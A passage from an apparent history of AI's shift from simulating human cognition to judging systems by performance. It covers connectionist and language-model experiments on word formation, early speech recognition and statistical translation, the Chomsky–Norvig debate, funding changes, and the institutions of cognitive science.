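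Success with real verbs did not mean that the network generalised as people do. *Are we there yet?* (2019) re-examined its behaviour, and later researchers cite the paper as evidence that such networks agree poorly with people's answers for invented verbs. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) made the strongest claim, that networks had persistently failed over forty years to reproduce the pattern of children's errors. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate, but noted that the study of language had since absorbed the model's main idea, that learners rely on the statistics of what they hear.

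### Invented words and large language models

Berko's test suits large language models because they cannot have memorised the answer for a newly invented word. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, used it to revisit Rumelhart and McClelland's question. They invented 200 adjectives and tested whether a model was more likely to turn each into a noun with -ity or with -ness. English adjectives with some endings consistently take one suffix ("selfishness", never "selfishity"), while those with other endings, such as -ive and -ous, vary.

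They compared GPT-J, a language model, with two simple programs from psychology and linguistics, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy with stored words. Both programs were given the relevant words from GPT-J's training text. They predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the consistent endings, so regular behaviour could not show which mechanism GPT-J used. For the undecided endings, the analogy program predicted its choices better. GPT-J also made its choices with more confidence for common words than for rare ones, even where English is regular, which is hard to explain if it applies a rule that ignores individual words.

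Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers. The table shows the share of adjectives on which each program agreed with the majority of those speakers.

| Ending of the invented adjective | Analogy program | Rule program | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 76% | 72% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 64% | 56% | 50% | 40% |

Random guessing would give about 50%. The two programs counted each different word once, however often it occurred. Versions that counted every occurrence agreed less well with the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues inferred that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while the language models are influenced by how often each word occurs. So GPT-J supports the connectionists on one point, since it behaves regularly without anything like a rule, but it does not generalise as people do.

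Two studies from 2026 found other mismatches. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five small networks on Spanish verbs such as *poner*, "to put". The stem *pong-* appears in *pongo*, "I put", and in all subjunctive forms (a mood used for wishes and doubts), but nowhere else in the present tense. When given invented verbs, the networks extended the unusual stem within the subjunctive but not to the "I" form. The 107 Spanish speakers in an earlier experiment had tended to do the opposite.

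Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested sentence structure instead of word endings. People and models learned the verb "blorked" from active sentences in which white things blorked red things, a combination that fits no English verb. People could then work out who had blorked whom in passive sentences ("has been blorked by") about as well as in active ones. The models could do this only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, as when people blork drinks. The models were small, with at most a few billion adjustable weights, so the result may not hold for the far larger ones in use at the end of 2026.

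*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) asked models and native speakers for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages, Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is, probably because larger communities write more text for models to learn from. Children in small communities also learn their plurals, and from far less language than the models do.

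These experiments don't show how a child gets from "went" to "goed" and back, because they examined models after training and compared them mostly with adults. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) listed children's results on an invented language beside a model's for reference but left them out of the statistical comparison. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) follows networks as they learn and isolates a simple form of the competition between a rule and its exceptions. It uses artificial numerical problems because too many other things vary at once in real language. To test a network as a theory of how children learn, researchers would need to give it roughly the language that one child hears, in the same order, and compare its errors with the child's month by month.

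### Postcodes and a van

While psychologists argued over verbs, engineers took up the learning methods. The most useful was backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. The past-tense network had no units between input and output, and networks of that kind cannot learn some very simple tasks, such as turning on an output when exactly one of two inputs is on. A middle layer removes this limit, but nobody knows in advance what the middle units should do. Backpropagation works this out from the error at the output. Suppose an output unit is at 0.6 and should be at 1, so it is 0.4 too low. A middle unit connected to it with a weight of 0.5 gets a correction signal of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, meaning it should have been more active. One with a weight of −0.5 gets −0.2 and should have been less active. (The full formula also allows for how sharply each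 unit responds.) The network then adjusts the connections into the middle layer accordingly.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to read handwritten digits from zip codes on American mail. They trained a network on 7,291 digits and tested it on 2,007 others. It misread 102 of them, or about 5%. Because a postal service can have a person check doubtful cases, they also calculated that the network would have to set aside about 12% of the digits to reduce its error on the rest to 1%.

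The same year, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie-Mellon University described ALVINN, a network that steered a van. It took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 middle units, and chose one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction. On new pictures it came within two steps of the right direction about 90% of the time, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at walking pace or slower. Later versions learned in a few minutes from a person's driving, by copying which way the driver turned the wheel. Pomerleau did not need to know what the driver looked at or thought about. Researchers in speech recognition were by then judging their statistical systems in much the same way.

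The engineers kept much of the brain analogy. Their networks still had many simple units working side by side and stored what they learned in the strengths of the connections. LeCun's network even borrowed from the anatomy of vision. Each of its first units responded to a small patch of the image, as cells in the visual part of the brain do. Units responding to different patches shared the same weights, so the network could learn a stroke in one corner and recognise it in another.

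LeCun and Pomerleau dropped the comparison with people and treated errors only as something to reduce. Connectionists modeling the past tense had wanted their network to produce "goed" at the right point in its training, because children do, and a network that learned "went" without that error would have been a worse theory. LeCun and Pomerleau also didn't need a learning method that a brain could use. Pinker and Prince had already remarked that the way these networks learn from a teacher had no known counterpart in the nervous system, and backpropagation made the problem worse, since it sends precise error signals backwards through the connections. This was a serious difficulty for anyone who offered a network as a model of learning in the brain, but it didn't affect how well a network could read digits.

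## Speech and translation: statistics in place of models of the listener

Engineers who wanted machines to understand speech had more reason to study people than those who wanted machines to read postcodes, because listeners seem to use grammar, meaning and expectation to turn a continuous stream of sound into words. In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a five-year programme on speech understanding. Its teams tried to give their programs this kind of knowledge, but the method that eventually prevailed used little of it.

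### ARPA's targets and Hearsay-II

A study group led by Newell set the targets. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrow task, it should misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that performed 100 million instructions a second. None of these targets required a system to work as a listener does. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Newell considered his part in the programme a diversion from his study of the mind.

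Hearsay-II, from Carnegie-Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It consisted of independent modules called knowledge sources, each with a condition and an action, like a large production rule. One dealt with syllables, for example, and another with grammar. They communicated only through a shared data structure called the blackboard, where each module recorded its hypotheses and their credibility ratings. A scheduler ran whichever waiting action looked most useful.

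Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, follow the program through a question that lasted 2.25 seconds, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?":

1. One module cut the sound into short segments and compared each with 98 stored types of speech sound.
2. Others grouped the segments into syllables and looked up words that contained them, typically about 50 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary for each syllable.
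3. Others joined neighbouring words into phrases, used the grammar to predict what could come before or after, and checked those predictions against the sound.
4. When the program had both "are any" and "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", it merged them into a complete sentence with a rating of 85 out of 100.
5. It went on testing rivals, such as "are Reddy cited by", until none seemed likely to do better.

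Hearsay-II could start from any group of words it rated as probably correct and work in both directions. In one experiment it got 33% of sentences wrong this way, compared with 53% when it had to start from the first word.

Erman and his colleagues based the design of Hearsay-II on the presumption that a listener undoes, stage by stage, the steps by which a speaker turns an intention into sound. Rumelhart later adapted the design for a model of human reading. But Erman's team got their idea about listeners from analysing the task, and they judged Hearsay-II by its errors and computing time.

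### Harpy's single network

Harpy, Carnegie-Mellon's other system, used a single network instead of separate modules to recognise speech. The network combined the grammar, the pronunciations of all the words and the ways neighbouring words blur together. Every path through it was a sentence the system could recognise. For the same 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

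Harpy then searched for the path that best matched the sound. It worked from left to right and kept every path whose score was within a set distance of the best, a method called beam search. Lower scores mean better matches in this example. Suppose someone says "please show us everything", and after a few segments "please help" has a score of 12 and "please show" has 15. If the limit is 5, Harpy keeps both. The next segments fit "show" better, so the scores become 24 for "please help" and 16 for "please show", and Harpy drops "please help". A limit of 2 would have eliminated the correct path at the earlier comparison. Harpy usually examined only about 3% of the network.

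Erman and colleagues report these results for the four systems that the teams tested in September 1976. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next.

| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Branching factor | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie-Mellon) | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie-Mellon) | 1 | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
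| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| ARPA's target | many | not set | not set | under 10% | about 300 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. Its lead over HWIM and SDC is hard to interpret because their grammars allowed three to six times as many words at each point, which makes recognition much harder. The comparison with Hearsay-II is fairer, since both did the same task. Erman and his colleagues thought that Harpy won mainly because it was efficient enough to keep doubtful paths under consideration for longer. They added that its builders had tuned it more and given it better rules for the joins between words.

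### Newell reads Harpy as a theory

Newell then asked whether people might recognise speech as Harpy did. He recast the program as a production system in a chapter called "Harpy, Production Systems, and Human Cognition", which Erman and his colleagues described as "speculative but thorough". He usually worked from observations of people, as he and Simon had when building GPS, but here he started with a program that its builders had designed to meet a specification.

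Like the Logic Theorist, Harpy had the advantage, as a theory, that it worked. But it worked only for a small artificial language, and its way of storing knowledge is hard to reconcile with how people learn. Its builders had to recompile the network to add a word, whereas a person can often recognise an unfamiliar surname after hearing it once.

Routledge, the book's publisher, lists the next chapter as "Copycat Science or Does the Mind Really Work by Table Look-Up?" by the psychologist Donald Norman. The book also has a chapter on how people mishear fluent speech. Researchers could have tested Newell's proposal against such mishearings, as they had tested EPAM against people's forgetting.

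### IBM's two probabilities

A group at IBM led by Frederick Jelinek had meanwhile stopped looking for a theory of the listener. Jelinek came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, as he recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009). From that point of view, a speaker sends a string of words W, the listener receives only a sound A, and the problem is to find the most probable W. By Bayes' theorem,

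P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore it and choose the W that makes P(A given W) × P(W) largest. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that someone would say those words.

Suppose the recording fits "please chip the parts" slightly better than "please ship the parts". The numbers here are invented.

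| Candidate W | P(A given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| please ship the parts | 0.002 | 0.000008 | 0.000000016 |
| please chip the parts | 0.003 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000006 |

The system chooses "ship", whose product is about 27 times as large. A person would probably choose it too, perhaps because people know what companies do with parts. The system needs only the fact that the first sentence is more common in text.

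The group estimated P(W) by counting words. In the usual version, the probability of each word depends only on the two before it, so the chance of "parts" here depends on how often it follows "ship the". A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000³, or 125 billion, three-word sequences. Even 100 million words of text contain fewer than one in a thousand of them, so the system has to reserve a little probability for sequences that don't appear in the text.

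IBM was one of the few companies that had that much text in digital form in the 1970s, because the US government was suing it under antitrust law. The historian Xiaochang Li explains in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the company had filled a warehouse with keypunch operators to copy more than 100,000 pages of testimony onto punched cards. By 1984 the system could transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, according to Communications of the ACM, but each sentence took all night to process on a mainframe.

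Jelinek joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. In 1987 he called statistics "the natural way for the machine" and added that a flying machine does not flap its wings. IBM did not classify the work as AI.

Li describes this as a move from simulating how people decide to predicting what they decide. That fairly describes IBM's aims but overstates the break with ARPA's systems, since Harpy already searched one large network for the best match. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes it as a cross between Hearsay-I and an earlier program called Dragon, whose network had probabilities on its links. Harpy left out the probabilities, which IBM relied on. IBM's larger change was to have a computer estimate from text what Harpy's builders had written down as grammar.

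### The Canadian parliament in two languages

In 1988 IBM began to apply the same formula to translation, "in opposition to linguistics and artificial intelligence", as Ney (2012) put it in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*. The group used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The system treats a French sentence F as though someone had meant to say an English sentence E and it had come out in French, then chooses the E that makes P(F given E) × P(E) largest.

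To estimate P(F given E), the program must work out which words correspond, although nobody has marked the matches. The simplest version of the method can do this from two pairs of phrases, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first, the program treats every English word as equally likely to produce any of the three French words. For each pair, it divides the credit for each French word among the English words in the matching phrase. It then recalculates the probabilities and repeats the process with the new figures.

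| Correspondence | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" produces "la" | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| "the" produces "maison" | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| "house" produces "maison" | 33% | 50% | 57% |
| "house" produces "la" | 33% | 50% | 43% |

"La" appears beside "the" in both pairs, so the match between those two words becomes stronger. That makes "house" the more likely match for "maison". Further rounds strengthen both matches.

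P(E) determines the order of the English words. For "la maison bleue", a crude table of word correspondences gives "the house blue" and "the blue house" the same score, but the second is far more common in English text. The system gets the order right without a rule that most French adjectives follow their nouns. It also has no representation of what either sentence means, and nothing like Schank's scripts for what usually happens in a debate.

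In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks remarked that almost all AI programs for language strongly emphasized knowledge. A standard example was the pair "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana". To tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, a system seemed to need to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. A statistical system can instead use the fact that "fruit flies" often occurs in text as the name of an insect. This evidence is less reliable for unusual sentences, but collecting it takes almost no effort.

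### One test for everyone

In 1976 ARPA's teams used different speakers, sentences and grammars, and Erman and colleagues complained that there was no agreed way to allow for the differences. When DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it removed these differences. Working with the US National Bureau of Standards (renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1988), it gave every laboratory the same recordings to train on, then tested all the systems on new recordings and scored them by one rule. This kind of comparison is called a shared-task evaluation. Charles Wayne, who joined DARPA in 1988 and managed its speech and language programmes, made it the normal way of working.

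The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "please ship the parts today" and the system prints "please chip parts today now", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra. That is three errors in five words, or a rate of 60%.

This score is easy to check and hard to dispute, unlike Colby's ratings of PARRY. But a system that prints "chip" for "ship" gets the same penalty as one that prints "Wednesday", although only the first error resembles a human mishearing. A faithful model of a listener, lapses included, would therefore score worse than a less human system that made fewer mistakes.

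Shared data can also be used to score systems on how well they predict human behavior. Research on the chess program Maia, for example, compares systems by how well they predict people's moves, including blunders. DARPA could in principle have asked for systems that predicted what people mishear. But it wanted accurate transcripts, so researchers who studied listeners had to show that their work lowered the error rate.

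By about 1992, statistical methods had become mainstream in research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Some of the researchers who adopted them had spent years on the older methods. The computational linguist Eugene Charniak said that he and many others had taken a "false track" by basing their field on logic (Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award*, 2011). The computer scientist Peter Norvig recalls in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that he spent about 14 years on logical rules before switching to statistical methods, and that he saw nobody switch from statistics to rules.

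### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

Chomsky had long denied that probability could explain grammar. In 1969 he called the notion of the "probability of a sentence" entirely useless. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, Steven Pinker asked him about the success of statistical models. Chomsky answered that they had had some successes and many failures, and that researchers were using a notion of success that was new to science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". In his view, a model that predicts what people say explains nothing unless it reveals some principle behind what they say.

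Norvig wrote his essay in response. He agreed that engineering success is not the only measure of science, but argued that it is evidence a model has got something right. He also denied that prediction was a new aim. He looked through recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and concluded that every article was more about accurate description than insight. He admitted that this was a rough judgment. An article that reports a measurement may also depend on a theory that explains it. Astronomy is a stronger example, since people used tables to predict eclipses long before anyone could explain them by gravity, though astronomers rightly valued the explanation when it came.

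The two men also disagreed about what probabilities can do. Chomsky had pointed out that English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle" but "she never, ever, ever fiddles". A system that uses only the two previous words has "ever, ever" in both cases, so it cannot choose the right verb form. Using more words does not solve the problem, because a speaker can always add another "ever". Norvig accepted this argument against tables of neighbouring words, but not against probabilistic models in general. A grammar that assigns probabilities to whole sentence structures can link the verb to its subject at any distance.

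Another of Chomsky's examples has held up less well. In 1957 he observed that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred, yet only the first is grammatical, and he took this as a problem for models based on what people have already said. Fernando Pereira later trained a simple statistical model on newspapers, and it calculated that the first sentence was about 200,000 times as probable as the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model trained on books published before 1955 and got a ratio of about 10,000.

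One of Norvig's examples shows where he and Chomsky still disagree. When n judges all shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. A table can give the same answers for up to nine judges: 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on to 36. Norvig calls the formula and the table the same theory over that range, but he grants that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth judge, because it gives 45 and the table has no entry. That is a reason to want more than a table, as Chomsky did. But Norvig is also right that a tidy rule can be worse than a table. In a trillion words of English, "I before E" holds about 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" reduces this to 75% because of words like "science" and "species".

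Norvig went on to argue that people must use something like probabilistic reasoning, because what they hear is noisy and ambiguous. Charniak took a similar position in his 2011 lecture "The Brain as a Statistical Inference Engine—and You Can Too", listed in ACL's *Lifetime Achievement Awards*. On this view, Jelinek's formula might describe listeners after all. But the argument is based on the demands of the task, and Simon and Newell had found that these reveal little about the mind that performs it. Any good listener has to favour likely sentences over unlikely ones, and experiments on people are needed to find out whether they do so by weighing two probabilities.

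Chomsky's approach also differed from cognitive simulation. In 1965 he wrote that the observed use of language could serve as evidence but could not be the subject matter of serious linguistics. He wanted to explain what speakers know, and he set aside much of what they do. Newell and Simon built their theories from hesitations, mistakes and changes of mind, which Chomsky considered irrelevant. IBM treated them as errors to remove.

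### The same argument about language models

A large language model estimates the probability of a sentence, the second half of Jelinek's formula, but it can use many thousands of earlier words instead of two. Such models now translate, summarise and answer questions, and they handle "she never, ever, ever fiddles" correctly. Chomsky's remark that statistical methods had produced a few successes and many failures no longer describes the field.

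Language models have also weakened an older argument about learning. Norvig quotes Chomsky's objection that no child could learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds, which would mean ten every second. Norvig replies that nobody supposed a learner would set them one at a time. Today's models adjust billions of parameters together and learn grammar without anyone building it in. This shows that a general learning method is enough to get grammar from text. But the models train on vastly more words than a child hears, so a child may need some innate help that the models replace with extra data.

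The complaint about explanation has held up better. Li applies it to the new systems, saying that data-driven methods predict the output of processes they cannot describe, and that language models are ignorant of the substance of what they produce and indifferent to it. As with Centaur, such predictions do not explain how people choose their words. But calling the models ignorant goes too far, because the aim of predicting text does not determine what a network has to learn to predict it well. For example, a system that accurately predicts the next line of a long calculation may have to keep track of the calculation.

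Norvig had written that people can learn from a model with billions of parameters by studying where it succeeds, where it fails and how it improves with more data. The experiments with invented adjectives and Spanish verbs did this. A researcher can also remove every sentence of a certain type from a model's training text, which nobody could do with the speech a child hears, and check whether the model still learns the construction. If it does, children may not need to hear such sentences either, provided that they learn from the remaining ones in a similar way.

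## Why the field's aims changed: money, measurement and institutions

Programmers working on chess, medical advice and speech had different reasons for judging a program by its results. But most of them began doing so between about 1970 and 1990, which suggests that the change also had shared causes. The main candidates are the terms on which governments and companies paid for research, a new theory of rational action, and the societies, conferences and journals through which AI researchers judged one another's work.

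### Government cuts in the 1970s

In the 1960s ARPA paid for much of the work at the largest American AI laboratories and left their directors fairly free to choose what to study. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct and apparent link to a specific military function. Congress softened the rule a year later, but ARPA's managers kept asking for definite goals. The 1971 speech programme, for example, called for systems that could handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words with no more than 10% errors.

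The amendment could directly hurt cognitive simulation only where the military was paying for it, and some of the work had civilian sponsors. A grant from the National Institute of Mental Health, for example, supported Chase and Simon's experiments on chess players. The amendment therefore helps explain why AI laboratories took on engineering goals, but not why research on human thinking lost its place in the field.

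In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and published his report in 1973. He sorted the research into three categories:

- A, advanced automation: machines for practical jobs, such as reading print or assembling products.
- B, bridge activity: robots and general problem-solving programs that were supposed to connect the other two categories.
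- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system: models meant to explain how brains and minds work, which researchers should test against evidence from neurobiology and psychology.

Lighthill found some worthwhile progress in categories A and C, though less than researchers had hoped, and very little in B. He expected researchers in A to move closer to industry and those in C to move closer to psychology and biology, leaving little to hold AI together as one field. Afterwards, British support for general AI research shrank to a few universities.

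Lighthill's argument supported models that researchers checked against human data. It weighed most heavily against programs like STRIPS, which served neither psychology nor any practical purpose. The psychologist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, whose reply appeared with the report, went further and argued that AI was valuable mainly for what it could contribute to the sciences of human thought. The British cuts therefore gave researchers a reason to choose between engineering and psychology, even though they were not aimed at cognitive modelling, and a field that had combined the two could lose its psychologists.

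In the usual account, given by Techopedia, Lighthill's report and an American report on machine translation helped cause an "AI winter", a shortage of money that lasted from 1974 to 1980. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, also counts this as the first of two winters. The historian Thomas Haigh, however, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. According to TWiT, which interviewed him, he accepts that laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie-Mellon went through a funding "frost", but thinks that people there mistook their own losses for a general decline.

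A field can gain members while its richest laboratories lose funding. Haigh's membership figures show that AI as a whole did not shrink, but they don't show how cognitive simulation fared. The work itself is better evidence, and it shows that research on human thinking continued through the supposed winter, whatever the elite laboratories lost. Schank's group had SAM running by 1975, Newell and Simon received the Turing Award that year, and Schank and Abelson published their book on scripts in 1977.

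### Strategic Computing and the expert-system bust

Funding returned on a much larger scale in the 1980s. In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion on computing research over ten years. DARPA proposed to demonstrate three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a program to help naval commanders manage a battle. Companies also spent around $1 billion on expert systems in 1985 alone, by Senator's estimate.

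Researchers who took this money had to produce something a sponsor could watch working. They could study people if it helped. An assistant that has to guess a pilot's intentions, for example, needs some model of the pilot. But DARPA did not need them to explain human thought. The boom therefore explains the change of aims better than the cuts do, because it drew far more people into AI and rewarded nearly all of them for how well their systems performed.

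The market for expert systems collapsed after 1987. Senator gives several reasons:

- The programs gave unreliable advice on cases at the edge of what their rules covered, and they could not learn.
- Companies had to pay to keep the rules up to date as well as to write them.
- Software firms sold empty "shells", programs for applying rules that the customer had to supply. Collecting the rules was the main cost, so customers wanted finished systems for their own line of business.
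- Many programs dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. A doctor spends little time on diagnosis, so even a perfect diagnostic program would save little time.
- Makers of special computers for Lisp, the language of most AI research, lost their customers to cheaper general-purpose machines.

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that, as a result, university research grants became harder to get and combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak until about 1999. He found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers.

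Researchers seem to have dropped expert systems faster than the companies using them did. Senator counted titles at a conference that accepted only systems already in use. The word "expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles in 1989, 8 of 21 in 1991, 1 of 19 in 1992 and 5 of 16 in 1994. At the main research conference, expert systems had disappeared from the titles by 1994.

The collapse hurt AI as a whole, but it did the most damage to a technology whose builders had already stopped trying to model experts' thinking. Commercial money does not seem to have been the only thing keeping researchers away from psychology. When it ran out, according to Senator, funders turned to specific applications such as image understanding and planning. The bust may also have harmed Soar and ACT, which used condition-action rules too, but neither Haigh nor Senator offers evidence of this.

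Haigh also sees a benefit, because researchers who had lost faith in the dominant approach had room for others. By the early 2010s they were spread over about a dozen conferences instead of two general ones. Brooks was less positive about the field of the early 1990s. He wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more", and complained of a retreat into specialised problems.

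### Probability and the rational agent

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, supplied one of the new approaches. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), he showed how a program could reason about uncertain causes with what he called a Bayesian network. Each node stands for something that may or may not be true, and links run from causes to effects. The programmer states how probable each effect is given its causes, and the program revises the probabilities throughout the network as evidence comes in.

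A cough with two possible causes shows what this adds to MYCIN's certainty factors. Suppose that 10% of patients have a cold and 10% have an allergy, independently of each other, and that a patient coughs if and only if at least one is present. The probability of a cough is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. For a patient who coughs,

P(cold given cough) = 0.10 / 0.19 = 0.53

The doctor then learns that the patient has an allergy. Because the allergy accounts for the cough, the cough is no longer evidence of a cold, and the structure of the Bayesian network brings the probability of a cold back down to 0.10. A MYCIN-style rule, "if the patient coughs, conclude a cold with strength 0.5", would leave the conclusion at 0.5 unless someone had written another rule about allergies.

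Pearl has credited Rumelhart's model of human reading as an inspiration for the way his Bayesian networks pass evidence from node to node. But he justified the method by the mathematics of probability, which a program can follow whether or not people do.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, recalled that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted probabilistic methods within a few years. In 1995 he and Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard textbook. They began by sorting definitions of AI into four groups:

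| | By comparison with people | By comparison with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Think humanly: reach results by the same steps as a person, as GPS was meant to | Think rationally: draw only correct conclusions, as in formal logic |
| **Acting** | Act humanly: behave so much like a person that a judge cannot tell the difference | Act rationally: choose the action expected to serve one's goals best, given what one knows |

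Russell and Norvig chose the last of these, acting rationally, and built their book around the rational agent. They preferred it to thinking rationally because it covers more, including reflexes such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove without first reasoning about it. They preferred it to thinking or acting like a human because rationality has a clear and general definition, while human behaviour is the product of a particular environment and an evolutionary history that nobody fully understands. They admitted that perfect rationality usually takes too much computation for any real machine.

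Human behaviour can differ from rational behaviour, as a well-known test of medical reasoning showed. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues told 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it that gives a false positive 5% of the time. They asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. If the test never misses a case, 1,000 people will include one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 said 95%.

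A program that simulates these doctors should usually give 95%, or at least make their mistake about as often as they do, while a rational agent should give 2%. One program cannot meet both standards, and a hospital would want the 2% answer. This is the strongest argument for Russell and Norvig's choice, though it addresses only what a machine should do, not how doctors think.

The rational agent also brought back the idea of a decision-maker who looks for the best option, which Simon had spent much of his career criticising. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978 largely for arguing that people and organisations settle for an option that is good enough, as the chess program NSS did, because they have too little time and knowledge to look for the best one. Haigh notes that the agent concept tied AI to economics and operations research (the mathematical study of efficient decisions),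 neither of which earlier AI textbooks had discussed.

Psychologists also used the theory. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, cite work by Anderson and others on how far human behaviour is rational given a person's goals and surroundings. Researchers could therefore adopt probability and still try to explain people. The theory also probably came too late to have started the change in aims, because by 1988 chess programs had been searching every legal move for well over a decade and XCON had been checking orders for eight years. Pearl and the textbook stated the performance aim in general terms and taught it to students who had never learned another.

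### Two societies and one journal

Schank, Collins and the computational linguist Eugene Charniak founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 (Gentner, 2010, *Psychology in Cognitive Science*). In 1979 Collins, Schank and the psychologist Donald Norman incorporated the Cognitive Science Society. Newell, Simon, Schank and Searle were among the speakers at its first conference. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also dates from 1979 and held its first conference in 1980.

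The Cognitive Science Society and AAAI did not begin as rivals; Newell spoke at the first cognitive science conference and was also AAAI's first president. But researchers could now present a new program to an AAAI audience without having to show how it compared with people, as cognitive scientists would ask them to do.

There is some evidence that AI researchers made that choice quickly. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, studied 221 articles from three periods of the society's journal: 1977–81, 1984–88 and 1991–95. Computer science was at first the most cited discipline. Its share of citations fell by 40% between the first two periods, and Schunn and colleagues noted that this coincided with the founding of AAAI. The share later partly recovered, to a little over a fifth of citations.

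Schunn and colleagues also looked at issues of two AI journals, *Artificial Intelligence* and *Machine Learning*, from late 1994 to mid-1996, and found no experimental studies of behaviour in either. Many papers had no experiment or simulation and typically offered mathematical proofs instead. This is the most direct evidence that AI researchers were not reporting experiments on people to one another by the mid-1990s. However, the count covers only about a year of each journal, and they did not repeat it for AI journals of the 1960s or 1970s, so it cannot show how much had changed.

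Gentner counted authors by discipline in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in each decade. Psychologists made up about a quarter of the authors in 1978 and more than half in 2008. For much of the journal's history, an issue held only about three to five papers, so some of her percentages may be based on fewer than ten papers.

In the larger sample used by Schunn and colleagues, by contrast, first authors' departments hardly changed up to 1995, except that the share from new cognitive science departments grew to almost a fifth by the last period. Psychology's rise in the journal therefore seems to have come mostly after 1995. Two other studies support this. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014), in *Interdisciplinarity at the journal and specialty level*, analysed the journal's references and placed its return to cognitive psychology in the 2000s. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science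 Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, reports Richard Cooper's figures for papers submitted since 2002, in which the share from AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%.

All these counts measure who wrote for one journal or what they cited, not what AI researchers were trying to do. A computer scientist who kept publishing there in 1990 may have been one of the few who still cared about human data. Cognitive modelling was doing well in the journal, where the share of articles that combined a simulation with behavioural data nearly doubled between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s. Such work was becoming hard to find in AI over the same period, as much of it had moved elsewhere.

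The two audiences also came to expect different things from a theory. Rosenbloom and Forbus explain that an AI theory of how to do a task has to let a machine do the task, whereas many models in cognitive science only predict something about people who do it. Their example is Fitts's law, which gives the time a person needs to move a pointer to a target:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

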